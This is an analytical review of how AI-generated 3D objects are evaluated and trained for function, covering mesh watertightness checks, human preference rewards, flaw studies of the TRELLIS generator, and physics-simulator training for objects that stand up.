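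The instructions for plausibility come unusually close to covering function. Participants had to judge whether the mesh "appears physically plausible" and is free of several faults, including "non-functional geometry". But they saw only the outside of an object on a screen, so they could mark down a cup for a handle that points inwards, but not for a wall that is too thin under an opaque glaze.

RewardCS has a related limit because it was trained on judgments from annotators who mostly saw outer surfaces. The mesh it receives can in principle include details that a picture leaves out, such as the inner wall of a mug. In Lang and colleagues' theory, access to the whole object does not help in this situation, because the judgments don't determine how to score the hidden part. RewardCS might still detect some hidden faults if they usually occur together with visible ones.

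This reward also fails when it is weighted too heavily. Zou and colleagues raised its weight from 10 to 20 over each run, and found that weights of 50 or 100 distorted the structure. So the kind of collapse seen in DreamReward is not limited to rewards learned from pictures.

In *Sculpting NeRF Geometry*, Moore, Gong and Hodgkinson (2026) use a generator that makes faces and represents them as a density field instead of a mesh, with a value for how solid each point in space is. They trained a reward on those values from a small set of preferences, and report a robust improvement in the geometry.

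### Reaching the early stages of a generator

DreamReward and DreamCS use a reward to guide each object as it takes shape. DPO changes the generator itself, which is a practical problem for generators that work in stages. In TRELLIS, for example, the first stage marks each grid cell as occupied or empty. Training normally calculates how a tiny change in the network would change the result, but a tiny change usually leaves every cell as it was, so a preference about the finished object doesn't indicate how to improve the first stage.

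This matters for function because the first stage determines much of the structure. If a mug 10 centimetres across fills the grid, each cell is about 1.6 millimetres wide. The second stage adds detail only in occupied cells, so it can hardly add an inner wall that the first stage left out.

One option is to train each stage separately. *SAM 3D* (2025), a system that reconstructs objects from photographs, applies DPO to its shape model and to its texture model, using pairs in which people had picked the better output. In *Circular-DPO*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that training the stages separately makes texture and geometry inconsistent. Their method first applies DPO to improve the finished objects, then samples new objects from the improved generator and forms new preference pairs from them to train the preceding stage. It gives more weight to pairs that seem more reliable.

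Li, Ma and colleagues report better alignment with human preferences. Their abstract describes those preferences only in general terms, without specifying the raters' criteria or how they viewed the objects. Regardless of those details, the feedback loop increases the votes' influence over the objects' structure, while the voters know no more about that structure than before.

### What preferences capture

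The usual alternatives to human votes also have serious gaps. Chamfer distance, a common geometric measure, averages how far the points on one surface are from the nearest points on another. It needs a reference object, and none exists for a mug a user has just thought up. Even with a reference, as Ebert points out, it does not measure visual appeal or how the polygons are arranged. A mug with a clumsy but shallow leaf pattern could be almost as close to the reference as one with a beautiful pattern.

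Zhang and colleagues measured how well automatic scores agree with expert votes in *3DGen-Bench*. For each pair of objects, they converted a metric's scores into a probability p that the first object wins, and compared it with the experts' judgment q:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A metric that always gives even odds scores 0.5. For objects made from images, a measure of similarity to the input picture scored 0.53 on average, a predictor of visual beauty 0.56, and OpenShape, which compares the object's 3D points with the prompt, 0.50. The paper's own model, trained on the votes, scored 0.77.

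The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older metrics. A metric whose scores lie so close together that p is always 0.51 for the better object gets only 0.51, even though it picks the right winner every time. Zhang and colleagues report that their model also leads on rank correlation, which doesn't have this problem, so the advantage is probably real. *Judging to Improve* (2026) cites earlier work consistent with this, in which low-compute geometric measures and picture–text similarity were unreliable for objects generated from single images, while different families of AI judges agreed fairly well with one another.

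Developers can learn things from preferences that they can't learn from measurements, including whether an object is what the user had in mind. Preferences can also cover more than general appeal if the questions are specific. *DeepMesh* (2025) trains on pairs meant to serve both geometric fidelity and aesthetic appeal. In 3DGen-Bench, the experts cast five separate votes on each of 13,680 pairs, giving 68,400 votes after cleaning. One of the videos they watched showed the shape without its texture. Separate votes can reveal differences that a single vote would hide. For example, Magic3D, which came third among the text-to-3D generators, did well on plausible geometry but less well on texture.

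Ebert proposes a similar, separate contest for 3D Arena, in which people would see only the wireframe and the polygon count. Voters could also judge function, for example by comparing cutaways of two mugs and saying which would hold more tea.

However, directing attention to geometry has limits if the geometry question is still about looks. The scoring model of Zhang and colleagues estimates plausibility by comparing the prompt with images that show which way each patch of surface faces. If the prompt asks for a mug, the model in effect measures whether the bare shape looks like one. Sealing the mug just below the rim might lower the score slightly, but a hidden crack would not change it.

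### No tests of printing or standing

Neither Ye and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues report printing their objects or testing whether they stand up, before or after adding the reward. The abstract of *Circular-DPO* mentions no such test. 3D Arena and 3DGen-Bench measure only preferences. A stability test would have been feasible, since Li and colleagues used a physics simulator to label objects for *DSO* in 2025.

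Their results therefore do not show whether preference training made the objects more or less usable. Some improvement is likely where a functional fault is also visible, because raters marked down missing parts and distorted shapes. The papers contain no evidence either way about wall thickness, balance or enclosed cavities. One of the prompts in *DreamReward* asks for a porcelain teapot with steam rising from the spout. Ye and colleagues show the result beside MVDream's to illustrate that it matches the prompt better, but do not report whether either teapot is hollow.

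## Watertight meshes and household objects that fail once printed

Before anyone prints a 3D model, software usually checks whether its mesh is watertight, meaning that the surface is closed and has a definite inside and outside. This check is quick and exact and needs no rater. But it would not show whether the teapots made with *DreamReward* are hollow, because a solid teapot also has a closed surface.

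### Counting edges

A mesh file lists corner points and the triangles that join them. A cube has 8 corners, and each of its 6 square faces is split into 2 triangles, making 12 triangles with 36 sides in total. On a closed surface, every edge is shared by exactly two triangles, so the 36 sides form 18 edges, which are the 12 edges of the cube and one diagonal across each square.

If one of the 12 triangles is deleted, software that counts how often each edge occurs in the remaining 11 will find 15 edges that occur twice and 3 that occur once. nTop, a maker of engineering design software, calls an edge with only one face a boundary edge. The three boundary edges form a loop around the missing triangle, so the software can locate the hole as well as detect it.

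Before printing, a program called a slicer cuts the mesh with horizontal planes to work out where each layer needs material. A plane through the intact cube gives a square outline, which the printer fills. If the plane passes through the missing triangle, the outline has a gap, and the slicer has to infer what to fill. Autodesk's *More about triangle meshes* therefore requires a closed surface for printing. The 3MF file format, now an international standard, has the same rule for printed parts, according to the code of lib3mf_core, a software library for reading such files.

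A thorough check also tests orientation. The mesh lists each triangle's corners in order, usually counter-clockwise as seen from outside, and the slicer uses this order to distinguish the outside from the inside. Neighbouring triangles should list the two corners of their shared edge in opposite orders. If someone reverses one triangle of the cube, every edge still belongs to two triangles, so counting triangles per edge doesn't reveal the error. An orientation check does, because the reversed triangle now lists the corners of all three edges in the same order as its neighbours.

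Reversing all 12 triangles makes the neighbours agree again, although the cube is now inside out. The volume reveals this. Software computes it by adding up a term for each triangle with corners a, b and c:

V = (1/6) Σ a · (b × c)

For a cube with sides of 1 centimetre, V is 1 if the triangles face outwards and −1 if they face inwards.

Self-intersection is another fault that the edge count misses. Suppose a designer makes a mug handle as a separate closed tube and pushes its ends into the wall of the mug. Every edge still borders two triangles and every triangle faces outwards, but the tube and the wall pass through each other, and the printed result depends on how the slicer handles the overlap.

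Programs differ in how much of this they test. The code library csgrs accepts a mesh if every edge occurs exactly twice, though its programmers left a comment saying it should also check orientation and look for triangles with zero area. nTop's definition of a closed mesh rules out edges with one face but allows edges with four, such as the edge where two cubes touch. Autodesk's definition rules out four-face edges too. Many models made by people would fail the stricter tests. *Thingi10K*, Zhou and Jacobson's paper on a collection of 10,000 models from the sharing site Thingiverse, describes self-intersecting and otherwise faulty meshes as endemic.

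### Sealed mugs and leaking cups

An ordinary open mug has a closed mesh. Its surface runs up the outside, over the rim and down into the cavity, and every edge belongs to two triangles, so the mouth does not count as a hole in the mesh. If a generator seals the top, the mug is either solid or has an enclosed space with its own inner surface. In both cases every edge still belongs to two triangles, so the mesh is watertight even though the mug cannot be used for drinking.

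More elaborate counting helps only a little. For a closed surface in one piece,

corners − edges + triangles = 2 − 2g

where g is the number of handles. The cube gives 8 − 18 + 12 = 2. A mug with one handle gives 0, but so does a solid lump in the shape of a mug, because in this kind of mathematics a cavity is just a deep dent. An enclosed cavity does show up, since its wall is a second closed surface and adds 2 to the total.

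A repair that satisfies the check can even ruin the mug. Suppose the generator makes the wall as a single sheet of triangles with no thickness. The sheet ends at the rim, so the rim is a loop of boundary edges and the software correctly reports a hole. The simplest way to close it is to fill the loop with triangles. This makes the mesh watertight but seals the top of the mug, so nothing can be poured in.

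A cup printed from a flawless watertight mesh may still leak. "Watertight" describes a surface in a file, which a home printer turns into strands of melted plastic, and water can seep between strands that did not fuse properly. A check establishes only the property it defines. Engineers call this verification, and distinguish it from validation, which means checking that the property is the one the user needs.

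Some checks test function more directly. In *MUSE*, the rubric for a printed container fails an object if the top opening is missing, if the walls are so thick that they nearly block it, or if the bottom is not closed. These rules depend on knowing that the object is a container. The edge count does not, so it works on any object but cannot detect that a mug is sealed. Software could simulate pouring water into the mesh from above and measure how much stays, but someone would first have to specify that the object is a mug and which way up it goes.

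*Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem with the objects people use to test printers, which usually combine many difficult features in one model and don't state what the print is for. The paper instead uses simple models that each isolate one difficulty, and pairs them with descriptions of their intended use.

### What TRELLIS gets wrong

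In *InstructMesh*, Faruqi and colleagues looked for faults of this kind in everyday objects. They took the 100 most popular entries on Thingiverse, skipping those that came only as separate parts, and obtained 120 models. They rendered one image of each and had TRELLIS rebuild the object from that image. Two experts in 3D modelling then compared every rebuilt model with its original, described each problem that would affect its function, and sorted the problems into nine types:

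| Flaw | Models affected | Matching count out of 111 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stray bumps or loose pieces | 65.8% | 73 |
| Missing openings or spaces for air or liquid | 48.6% | 54 |
| Solid parts made hollow, or hollow parts made solid | 36.9% | 41 |
| Features duplicated or fused together | 27% | 30 |
| Walls too thin or uneven | 20.7% | 23 |
| Moving joints fused solid | 13.5% | 15 |
| Missing connections between parts | 10.8% | 12 |
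| Gaps, tears or other topological errors | 9.9% | 11 |
| Features cut short | 9.9% | 11 |

They report that 94 of the 120 models (78.3%) had more than one type of flaw, and that the average was 2.4 issues per model.

The percentages in the table do not fit 120 models, since 48.6% of 120 is 58.3. All nine percentages fit whole counts out of 111. Those counts add up to 270, and 270 divided by 111 is 2.4, so the average also seems to be based on 111 models. Perhaps the calculation left out nine models that had no flaws. If so, 45% of all 120 models lacked an opening they needed, which is close to the published 48.6%.

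The edge count is best at detecting topological errors. Missing openings were about five times as common, and hollowing errors nearly four times, but a mesh with either fault can still be closed. A developer who screened objects for watertightness would therefore have accepted many of those that did not work. Counting separate surfaces would catch some of the loose pieces, but not a vase that was mistakenly left solid.

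Faruqi and colleagues attribute the flaws to training with images, which rewards appearance over geometry. That is plausible, but their study can't rule out a simpler cause. TRELLIS received only one picture of each object, and a side view of a vase does not show how deep the vase is. Repeating the test with a second picture taken from above would show how many of the missing openings were due to the single view. The study also covers only one generator, and the experts judged shapes on a screen without printing all 120 models, so some of the stray bumps might make no difference in use.

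### Asking novices to look for faults

The same paper presents a repair tool that lets the user paint over the faulty region and describe the change, for instance opening a mug's sealed lid. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, translates the description into one of six operations, such as thickening a wall or trimming material. The tool applies the operation to TRELLIS's coarse grid of cells, shows a preview with additions in green and removals in red, and has TRELLIS regenerate the mesh.

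Twelve students with no experience of 3D modelling tried it on five flawed models. They first inspected each model and named its faults aloud, then had up to ten minutes to repair it. They found 90.4% of the faults. An independent expert judged that they had repaired 140 of 156 (89.7%). In 11 cases, a student thought a repair had worked but the expert disagreed.

So people without training can see that a mug has no opening when asked to look for faults. Voters on 3D Arena could also turn the objects around, but nobody asked them whether the objects would work. Raters therefore probably miss some faults because of the question they are asked, not because of how the objects are displayed. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had no comparison group that only voted for a favourite. The 156 faults are also the same 13 faults seen by 12 people. Every model was flawed, so the study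 doesn't show how often novices would find fault with a sound one.

Missing openings and stray bumps were among the easiest faults for people to spot, and topological errors were the hardest. Software that counts edges detects topological errors, such as tears, more easily than missing openings or stray bumps. Having people check the openings and software check for tears would catch more faults than either method alone.

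Several kinds of flaw stay out of reach of the tool or its users:

- Walls that are too thin inside the object, and parts that don't quite fit, may come to light only in the slicer or after a failed print. The user has to see a fault in order to select it.
- Faults smaller than one cell of TRELLIS's grid are too fine for the tool to edit. On a mug of ordinary size, a cell is thicker than some printable walls.
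- Hinges and other moving joints need more precise geometry than the tool can produce, so Faruqi and colleagues left fused joints out.

The nine types don't include strength, heat resistance or leaking between layers, because comparing two shapes doesn't reveal them. Faruqi and colleagues printed six repaired designs, including the mug, a seashell whistle that sounds a clear tone, and a shrimp-shaped robot casing that let the robot walk. They present these as demonstrations, not as a systematic test of printing.

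A second study, with 12 new participants, was about the controls. Half preferred typing instructions, half preferred sliders, and all 12 wanted both. The participants saw the corrected model next to the flawed one, so the results are no further evidence of whether people can find faults.

Faruqi and colleagues suggest automatic detection as the next step, but it is unclear where the training labels would come from. In *Evaluating the printability of stl files with ML*, Henn and Hauptmannl (2025) trained a network to recognize common printing problems, using a dataset of about 150 models. They had not printed any of the models used for training, and they acknowledge that the labels may reflect their subjective judgment. Rather like a reward model, a network trained this way learns which shapes look unprintable to two experienced people.

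### Generators and repositories in 2026

Companies that sell 3D generators now advertise printability, but they mean different things by it. One of them, Meshy, has a checking service that gives an error for a mesh with more than 8 holes but only a warning for one with 8 or fewer, according to its *Analyze Printability API* documentation. The cube with a missing triangle would get a warning.

Meshy's wall-thickness test is optional and reports an error only if more than 5% of the surface is too thin. The two places where a handle joins a mug make up much less than 5% of the surface, so both could be dangerously thin without causing an error. For resin printers, the minimum thickness is 0.8 millimetres in the checking service, 0.5 in Meshy's *3D printing workflow*, and 0.3 in a comparison of generators that Meshy published as marketing.

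None of the checking service's measurements show whether a cavity is open. The workflow guide also advises users to add "solid, printable, no thin overhangs" to their text prompts, which is good advice for a chess piece but bad for a mug, because a mug needs an open cavity.

The marketing comparison reports that 97% of Meshy's figurines passed validation in Bambu Studio, a popular slicer, and that 55% of its models were fully watertight. If both figures describe the same models, at least 42% passed even though they weren't fully watertight, so passing the slicer is the weaker standard. 3Dnatives (2026) cautions that the 97% comes from internal testing and doesn't guarantee that a particular model will pass. Figurines are also an easy case, since they don't have to hold or carry anything. The comparison ranks Meshy and a rival, Hitem3D, joint first with 5 points out of 6, but one of Meshy's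 points is for connecting directly to a slicer, and without that criterion Hitem3D would lead 5 to 4.

Meshy's chief executive, Ethan Hu, told a trade publication that the share of the company's models that consumer printers recognized had risen from about 5% to over 90% in six months. The claim is hard to interpret because, as 3D Printing Industry's *When AI-generated geometry meets the limits of 3D printing* points out, the company did not define "printable", name the printers, or say whether recognized models print without repair.

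Meshy moved away from preference scores in its published evaluation of Meshy 7, released in August 2026. Meshy (2026) compares each generated shape with a reference shape kept out of training, and reports 81.0% for overall proportion and 59.8% for surface detail when the generator is given one image. All3DP's *Meshy 7 Wants to Put an End to Five-Legged Unicorns* notes that Meshy ran the benchmark itself and did not name the competitors. Comparing geometry avoids raters being swayed by lighting and colour, but it still measures likeness, so a mug with the right proportions and a sealed top might lose some marks without failing the benchmark.

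Other announcements focus more on printing. Tripo AI's *The Teapot Test, Reimagined* argues that the next benchmark should be whether a model works in a slicer, a game engine or a robot simulator. In November Meshy published a printability benchmark, *Same Prompt, More Complete Prints* (2026). A finished print is better evidence than a file that slices, but a teapot can slice and print without trouble and still be unusable because it is sealed shut.

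Model-sharing sites have responded in different ways. Printables lets users exclude AI-generated models from searches or hide them entirely. Stevenson (2026), in *Could AI Generators Eventually Replace 3D Model Repositories?*, links these options to complaints about designs that nobody has ever printed successfully. MakerWorld has instead announced Aimia, a service that runs five generators and lets users compare the results. Aimia is supposed to produce closed meshes, but in early November it had only a waiting list. Users would still choose among those meshes by eye, as when picking a mug from a batch.

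Stevenson expects such services to do well with vases and decorative figures, but he thinks a generated shelf bracket would probably have the wrong dimensions and be too weak.

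## Objects that must stand up: feedback from a physics simulator

Checking whether a shelf bracket will hold takes a detailed simulation of loads and materials. Standing upright is a simpler requirement, and nearly every cup, lamp and figurine has to meet it. An object with a watertight mesh can still fall over, but a physics simulator can test for this automatically. Researchers have used simulators to correct generated objects one at a time, and to train a generator with feedback from the simulator instead of a rater.

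### When an object stands

Gravity acts on an object as if all its weight sat at one point, the centre of mass. The floor can only push upwards, and only where the object touches it. The support polygon is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points of contact. The upward pushes can balance the weight if the centre of mass is directly above this area; otherwise, the object tips over.

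Suppose a figurine has feet 20 millimetres long. Its centre of mass is 18 millimetres forward of the heels and 60 millimetres up, so it stands with 2 millimetres to spare. If the front 3 millimetres of each sole curved upwards by 0.2 millimetres, about the thickness of one printed layer, the figurine would look identical on a screen. But its soles would now touch the table only up to 17 millimetres from the heels, behind the centre of mass, so it would tip forwards. By the time its toes touched the table, it would have leaned almost 4 degrees. This would move the centre of mass to about 22 millimetres forward of the heels, past the tips of the toes, so the figurine would keep falling.

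An object that balances may still fall when nudged. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Atlas3D*, give the example of a triangle resting on its tip, which can stay up in a simulator but never on a real table. They therefore also want a slight tilt in any direction to raise the object's centre of mass, so that gravity pulls it back. The first figurine barely passes, since it falls if it leans more than about 1.9 degrees. A wider base or a lower centre of mass would let it lean further without falling.

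### The simulator as rater

Li and colleagues call their method Direct Simulation Optimization, or DSO. It has four steps:

1. They took about 13,000 models from Objaverse, a large collection of 3D objects. They kept only objects that stand in their original form, and only people, animals and everyday items, which often have two legs or a tall, slender shape.
2. They rendered six images of each object and had TRELLIS build four new objects from each image, which gave 312,000.
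3. The simulator MuJoCo placed each new object upright on flat ground and let it settle. An object that ended up tilted by less than 20 degrees counted as stable.
4. They used these labels to train TRELLIS further.

Nobody had to look at the objects or supply correct 3D shapes for training. The researchers trained only the first stage of TRELLIS, because stability depends mostly on coarse shape.

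A yes-or-no label is awkward for ordinary training, which works by small improvements. An object that misses standing by a millimetre gets the same label as one with no legs. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by running all the simulations beforehand and then training on how well the generator removes noise from each labelled object. Let e(x) be the generator's squared error when it removes noise from object x, and e_ref(x) the error of the frozen reference. For a stable object w and an unstable object l made from the same image, the DPO loss is

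loss = −log σ( −k · [ (e(w) − e_ref(w)) − (e(l) − e_ref(l)) ] )

where k combines β with some weights for the amount of noise. Suppose k is 100 and all the errors start at 0.20, which again gives a loss of 0.69. If training lowers the error on the stable object to 0.19 and raises it on the unstable one to 0.21, the loss falls to 0.13. The pair then pulls on the network only about a quarter as hard as it did at first.

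Their alternative, direct reward optimization (DRO), doesn't need pairs. Apart from the weights, it is simply

loss = e(x) if x is stable, and −e(x) if x is unstable

so training makes the generator better at producing stable objects and worse at producing unstable ones. If all four objects made from an image fall over, DPO has no pair to learn from, but DRO can use all four. However, the DRO loss has no σ to weaken the pull and no reference to hold the generator near its starting point. The error on unstable objects can go on rising, so it matters when the developer stops.

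### Results on 65 objects

The test set consisted of 65 plants, animals and characters whose original shapes stand up. Li and colleagues rendered 12 images of each, 780 in all, and kept these objects out of their own training data. F-score, like Chamfer distance, measures how closely a generated shape matches the original.

| Version of TRELLIS | Stable | Average final tilt | Chamfer distance (lower is better) | F-score (higher is better) |
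| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 85.1% | 14.1° | 0.0485 | 73.12 |
| Fine-tuned on stable examples only | 89.5% | 10.2° | 0.0440 | 76.17 |
| Trained with DPO | 95.1% | 5.4° | 0.0480 | 73.62 |
| Trained with DRO | 99.0% | 1.9° | 0.0440 | 76.17 |

The gain in stability is large. If each image produced one object, about 116 fell before training and about 8 after DRO.

In both the preprint and the published conference version, the geometry figures for DRO and for fine-tuning on stable examples are identical to the last digit, yet the text says that fine-tuning on stable examples gives better geometry. This may be a copying error. The DRO figures appear in two other tables, and a second DRO run gave similar ones (0.0455 and 76.05), so the fine-tuning row is more likely to be wrong. The table still supports the claim that neither DPO nor DRO made shapes less accurate on average, but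 it can't show whether DRO or plain fine-tuning gives better shapes.

Li and colleagues suggest that unstable examples help so much because a generator trained only on stable objects mostly learns about shape in general, whereas one trained on both kinds learns more about what makes an object stand. The amount of data is probably not the main reason. DPO and DRO did have more of it, since the fine-tuning used only 72,000 of the 312,000 objects, but DPO gave comparable results with a sixteenth of the data, about 19,000 objects.

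The 72,000 figure would mean that only 23% of the generated objects stood, but Li and colleagues report in the same paper that about 70% of TRELLIS's objects stand when it works from images of stable objects in its training set. They do not explain the difference.

The method also worked without any existing 3D models. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 descriptions, turned these into pictures with an image generator, and built and simulated 64,000 objects from them. After the 3D generator was trained on these objects, 93.5% of the test objects stood with DPO and 97.6% with DRO.

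Results were more modest on photographs of harder objects. Li and colleagues collected 30 pictures of alarm clocks and 30 of motorcycles on kickstands. Training raised the share of stable objects from 67.5% to 85.0% for clocks and from 44.4% to 58.1% for motorcycles. They note that the method needs a generator that already makes some stable objects, since otherwise there are no good examples to reinforce.

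Dang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DensiCrafter*, tested the trained generator on 150 other objects, chosen because they are hard to balance. When generated from a single picture, 68.0% of the objects stood with the original TRELLIS, 83.3% with the DPO version and 91.3% with the version trained without pairs, which they label DSO. The improvement therefore also appeared in another group's test. But the DSO objects contained about 72% more material than those from the original TRELLIS. Thicker legs or larger feet could explain this, and these may suit a toy but not an accurate copy of a heron.

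### Correcting each object separately

Before DSO, researchers usually stabilized objects one at a time. Chen and colleagues' method, Atlas3D, generates a rough object from text and then refines it with score distillation, the technique that DreamReward uses. During refinement it adds two main penalties. The first simulates the object and measures how far it has rotated by the end. This requires a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in the shape would change the outcome. The second is meant to penalize a shape if a small tilt would lower its centre of mass, though the printed formula swaps the heights before and after the tilt, presumably by mistake. Further terms keep the surface smooth.

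Chen and colleagues compared their method with Magic3D, the generator they built on, using 107 prompts for things that could reasonably stand. Their measure of average tilt over time was 0.389 for Magic3D and 0.060 for their method. The second penalty helps most when the object starts slightly crooked. Their goose always stood when it started upright, with or without that penalty. When they tilted it at random by up to 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees, it stood in 99% of trials with the penalty and 71% without.

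PhysComp adjusts a finished object's shape until the centre of mass is above the support polygon. Li and colleagues tested it on 11 objects that were difficult for TRELLIS. Only 46.2% of runs produced an object within the 30-minute limit, and 80.3% of those objects stood. So 37% of all runs ended with a standing object, whereas 54.5% of TRELLIS's uncorrected objects had stood. The 37% figure may understate what PhysComp can do, because a sensible user would keep the original whenever a correction failed, and PhysComp ran far more slowly on Li and colleagues' computers than its developers had reported.

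Atlas3D also did worse than the original TRELLIS, with 69.4% of its objects standing. That comparison is little evidence about correction itself, because Atlas3D started from captions instead of images and used an older type of generator. The difference in speed is clearer. Li and colleagues report about 2 hours per object for Atlas3D, 15 minutes for PhysComp and 10 seconds for TRELLIS, with or without their training. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026), a survey, calls training on simulator feedback the "more principled" direction. The advantage depends on how many objects someone wants, since 2 hours may be an acceptable wait for a single figurine.

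### Accurate shapes that fall and the flat base

Li and colleagues generated 800 objects with the original TRELLIS and compared each one's geometric accuracy, measured by Chamfer distance, with its final tilt. They found no statistically significant correlation, and at most a very slight tendency for more accurate shapes to be more stable. Developers therefore can't rely on the usual geometry benchmarks to judge whether objects will stand.

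The figurine with the curved soles shows how this can happen. Chamfer distance averages over the whole surface, so a 0.2-millimetre change at the toes hardly affects it. A thick coat or a clumsy face could affect it a lot without making the figurine fall. A shape benchmark therefore can't replace a stability test. The result also means that making objects more stable need not make them less accurate, which fits the table above.

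The 800 objects cover only the range of errors that TRELLIS normally makes, so accuracy and stability may still be related outside that range. For example, a perfect copy would stand, because every original in the main test set stands.

Outside that range, when Li and colleagues trained with DPO for longer, stability continued to improve but the shapes became much worse. Eventually the generator put a flat slab under the object to stop it toppling. Li and colleagues call this cheating, but it worked in the simulator because the label recorded only the final tilt. With DRO, further training stopped helping sooner. After 4,000 steps, 99.0% of objects stood. After another 1,000 steps, 98.7% stood and the Chamfer distance had nearly doubled, from 0.0440 to 0.0853.

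This is an example of Goodhart's law, with a physical test as the measure. Unlike a sealed cavity or a weak handle, though, the slab is obvious, so a person comparing the object with the input picture would catch a fault that the simulator scored as a success.

Whether the slab is a fault depends on what the user asked for. Sculptors often put figures on bases, and a base might please someone who wants a toy soldier but would not please someone who wants a reconstruction of a particular heron. Li and colleagues wanted objects that both stand and match the picture, but they simulated only whether the objects stand and relied on limited training to preserve the match.

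A flat bottom is enough to make most objects stand, even without training. Slicing a thin layer off the underside of every TRELLIS object makes 94.2% of them stand, almost as many as after DPO, though with somewhat worse geometry. Chen and colleagues point out that the cut fails if the centre of mass isn't above the new flat area, and that someone has to choose how much to remove.

Dang and colleagues' method hollows out the inside of an object and may also add a thin layer at the bottom, similar to the slab but only two grid cells high. It needs no simulation while it runs, because it uses formulas that reward a large contact area, a low centre of mass, and a centre of mass near the middle of the contact area. For objects that TRELLIS made from single pictures, the method raised the share that were stable from 68.0% to 83.3% while using 22% less material. Most of the outer surface stays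 the same, so a picture would show little of why one object stands and another doesn't.

### What the drop test assumes

Li and colleagues simulate each object for 10 seconds, treating it as rigid and equally dense throughout. But home printers usually make a solid shell and fill the inside with a sparse lattice, which moves the centre of mass. Filling a mug also moves its centre of mass. The test starts with the object upright on level ground and doesn't include any bumps.

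The 20-degree limit is lenient for some objects. A mug with a lump under its base might come to rest at 19 degrees and count as stable. If the mug is 8 centimetres wide, the coffee would stand about 1.4 centimetres higher at one side than in the middle, so a reasonably full mug would spill. A figurine with the same lean would only look odd.

Li and colleagues did vary some of these conditions, and found that DRO training also helped objects stand from a slight tilt. With random starting tilts of up to 0.08 radians (4.6 degrees), 93.7% of objects stood after DRO, compared with 77.2% from the original TRELLIS.

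Changing the simulator made a bigger difference. In Isaac Gym, another physics simulator, 97.3% of the original TRELLIS objects stood, up from 85.1% in MuJoCo, so most of the objects that fell in MuJoCo apparently stand in Isaac Gym. DRO raised the Isaac Gym figure to 99.6%. The order of the methods was the same in both simulators across all 65 objects, but it changed on the 11 difficult ones. There, PhysComp's corrected objects stood more often than the uncorrected ones in MuJoCo (80.3% against 54.5%) but less often in Isaac Gym (83.9% against 93.9%). The two programs may handle contact between surfaces differently, which would matter a lot for an object resting on a few small points. If Isaac Gym is closer to reality, the original problem was much smaller than it appeared in MuJoCo, but confirming that would require tests on physical objects.

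Li and colleagues show photographs of printed objects standing up, but they don't report how many they printed or how many fell. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. They printed eight figures made with Atlas3D and the eight corresponding figures from Magic3D. Ten people tried to stand each figure on a table five times, making 800 attempts in total. The Atlas3D figures stood in 92.25% of attempts and the Magic3D figures in 7%. When a person placed the figures with a remote-controlled robot arm, the Atlas3D figures stood in 90.6% of attempts and the Magic3D figures in 6.25%.

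Sixteen figures are a small sample, and the researchers chose which ones to print. But a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance, and it appeared for all eight subjects. It shows that optimizing a figure in a simulator can help it stand on a real table.

The two methods' printed figures behaved completely differently, but the methods scored similarly on appearance. When GPT-4o compared pictures of objects from the 107 prompts, its ratings put the methods only 58 Elo points apart, which means the higher-rated one would win about 58 comparisons in 100. Their scores for matching the prompt were also close, at 25.4 for Atlas3D and 25.8 for Magic3D. These scores cover a larger set of objects than the eight printed figures, so the comparison between appearance and physical behavior is not exact.

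### From standing alone to standing in use

Later researchers have applied similar tests to whole scenes, where objects touch and support one another. *SimuScene* (2026) applies preference training to objects partly hidden by others, whereas DSO used single objects. *RAPP3R* (2026) counts an object as stable if it drifts less than 5 centimetres and rotates less than 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees. It outperformed earlier methods on this test although its training did not enforce stability directly, a result the paper attributes to fewer overlapping and floating objects. The percentages of "stable" objects in these studies can't be compared directly because their tests differ.

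Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HSImul3R*, test furniture while a simulated person uses it. They reconstruct a person and an object, such as a chair, from photographs or video and put both into a simulator. To count as stable, the object must stand on its own, the whole scene must settle, and the person must still be in contact with the object at the end. The last condition excludes cases where the person kicks the chair away and ends up beside it. They then use this stricter label to train a generator called MIDI with essentially the DRO loss.

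| Generator | Stands alone | Stable in easy scenes | Stable in hard scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIDI | 79.2% | 29.6% | 5.2% |
| MIDI trained with DSO | 87.2% | 38.8% | 7.9% |
| MIDI trained on the stricter test | 91.5% | 53.7% | 13.9% |

Training on whether objects could stand helped a little in use, and training on use helped more. Even the best version failed in most of the hard scenes. More than nine in ten of its objects could stand by themselves, so a developer who measured only standing would have wrongly thought the furniture was nearly finished.

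Even when the furniture is sound, a simulation can fail because the reconstruction puts the person in the wrong place or the simulated body moves badly. When Cao and colleagues left out the term that keeps the body close to the object, the person often kicked objects away. The training signal and the test scenes come from the same collection of recordings, with only three volunteers and a small range of chairs, tables and sofas, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar furniture.

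## Objects that must be built: print supports and toy-brick models

A simulator can place a chair on the floor before anyone has built it, but someone has to print, mill, bend or assemble a real one. Whether they can do so at acceptable cost depends on the manufacturing process as well as the shape.

Each layer that a home 3D printer lays down needs something beneath it. If a letter T, 10 centimetres tall, is printed upright, its arms begin in mid-air, so the printer has to build scaffolding under them, called supports. Supports use plastic and time, and often leave rough patches when broken off. The same T printed upside down needs none. A common rule is that a surface can lean outwards by up to 45 degrees from vertical without support.

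A milling machine cuts the T out of a solid block instead. On a three-axis machine the cutter always points the same way, so it can't reach under the arms of an upright T. A five-axis machine can tilt the cutter or the block to reach them. A sealed hollow ball is the reverse case, since a printer can build a wall around an empty space but no cutter can get inside without breaking through. A picture of the T or the ball would be the same in every case, because it doesn't show the machine, the tools or which way up the object will be made.

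In *BenDFM*, Ballegeer and Benoit (2026) sort measures of manufacturability by whether they depend on particular machines and tools, and by whether they concern feasibility or effort. No milling set-up can make an internal void, whereas an undercut (a surface hidden from the cutter by material above it) is a problem only for some machines. A hole's depth divided by its diameter measures effort from shape alone, but a rule that rejects every hole deeper than, say, ten diameters is based on a particular set of drills.

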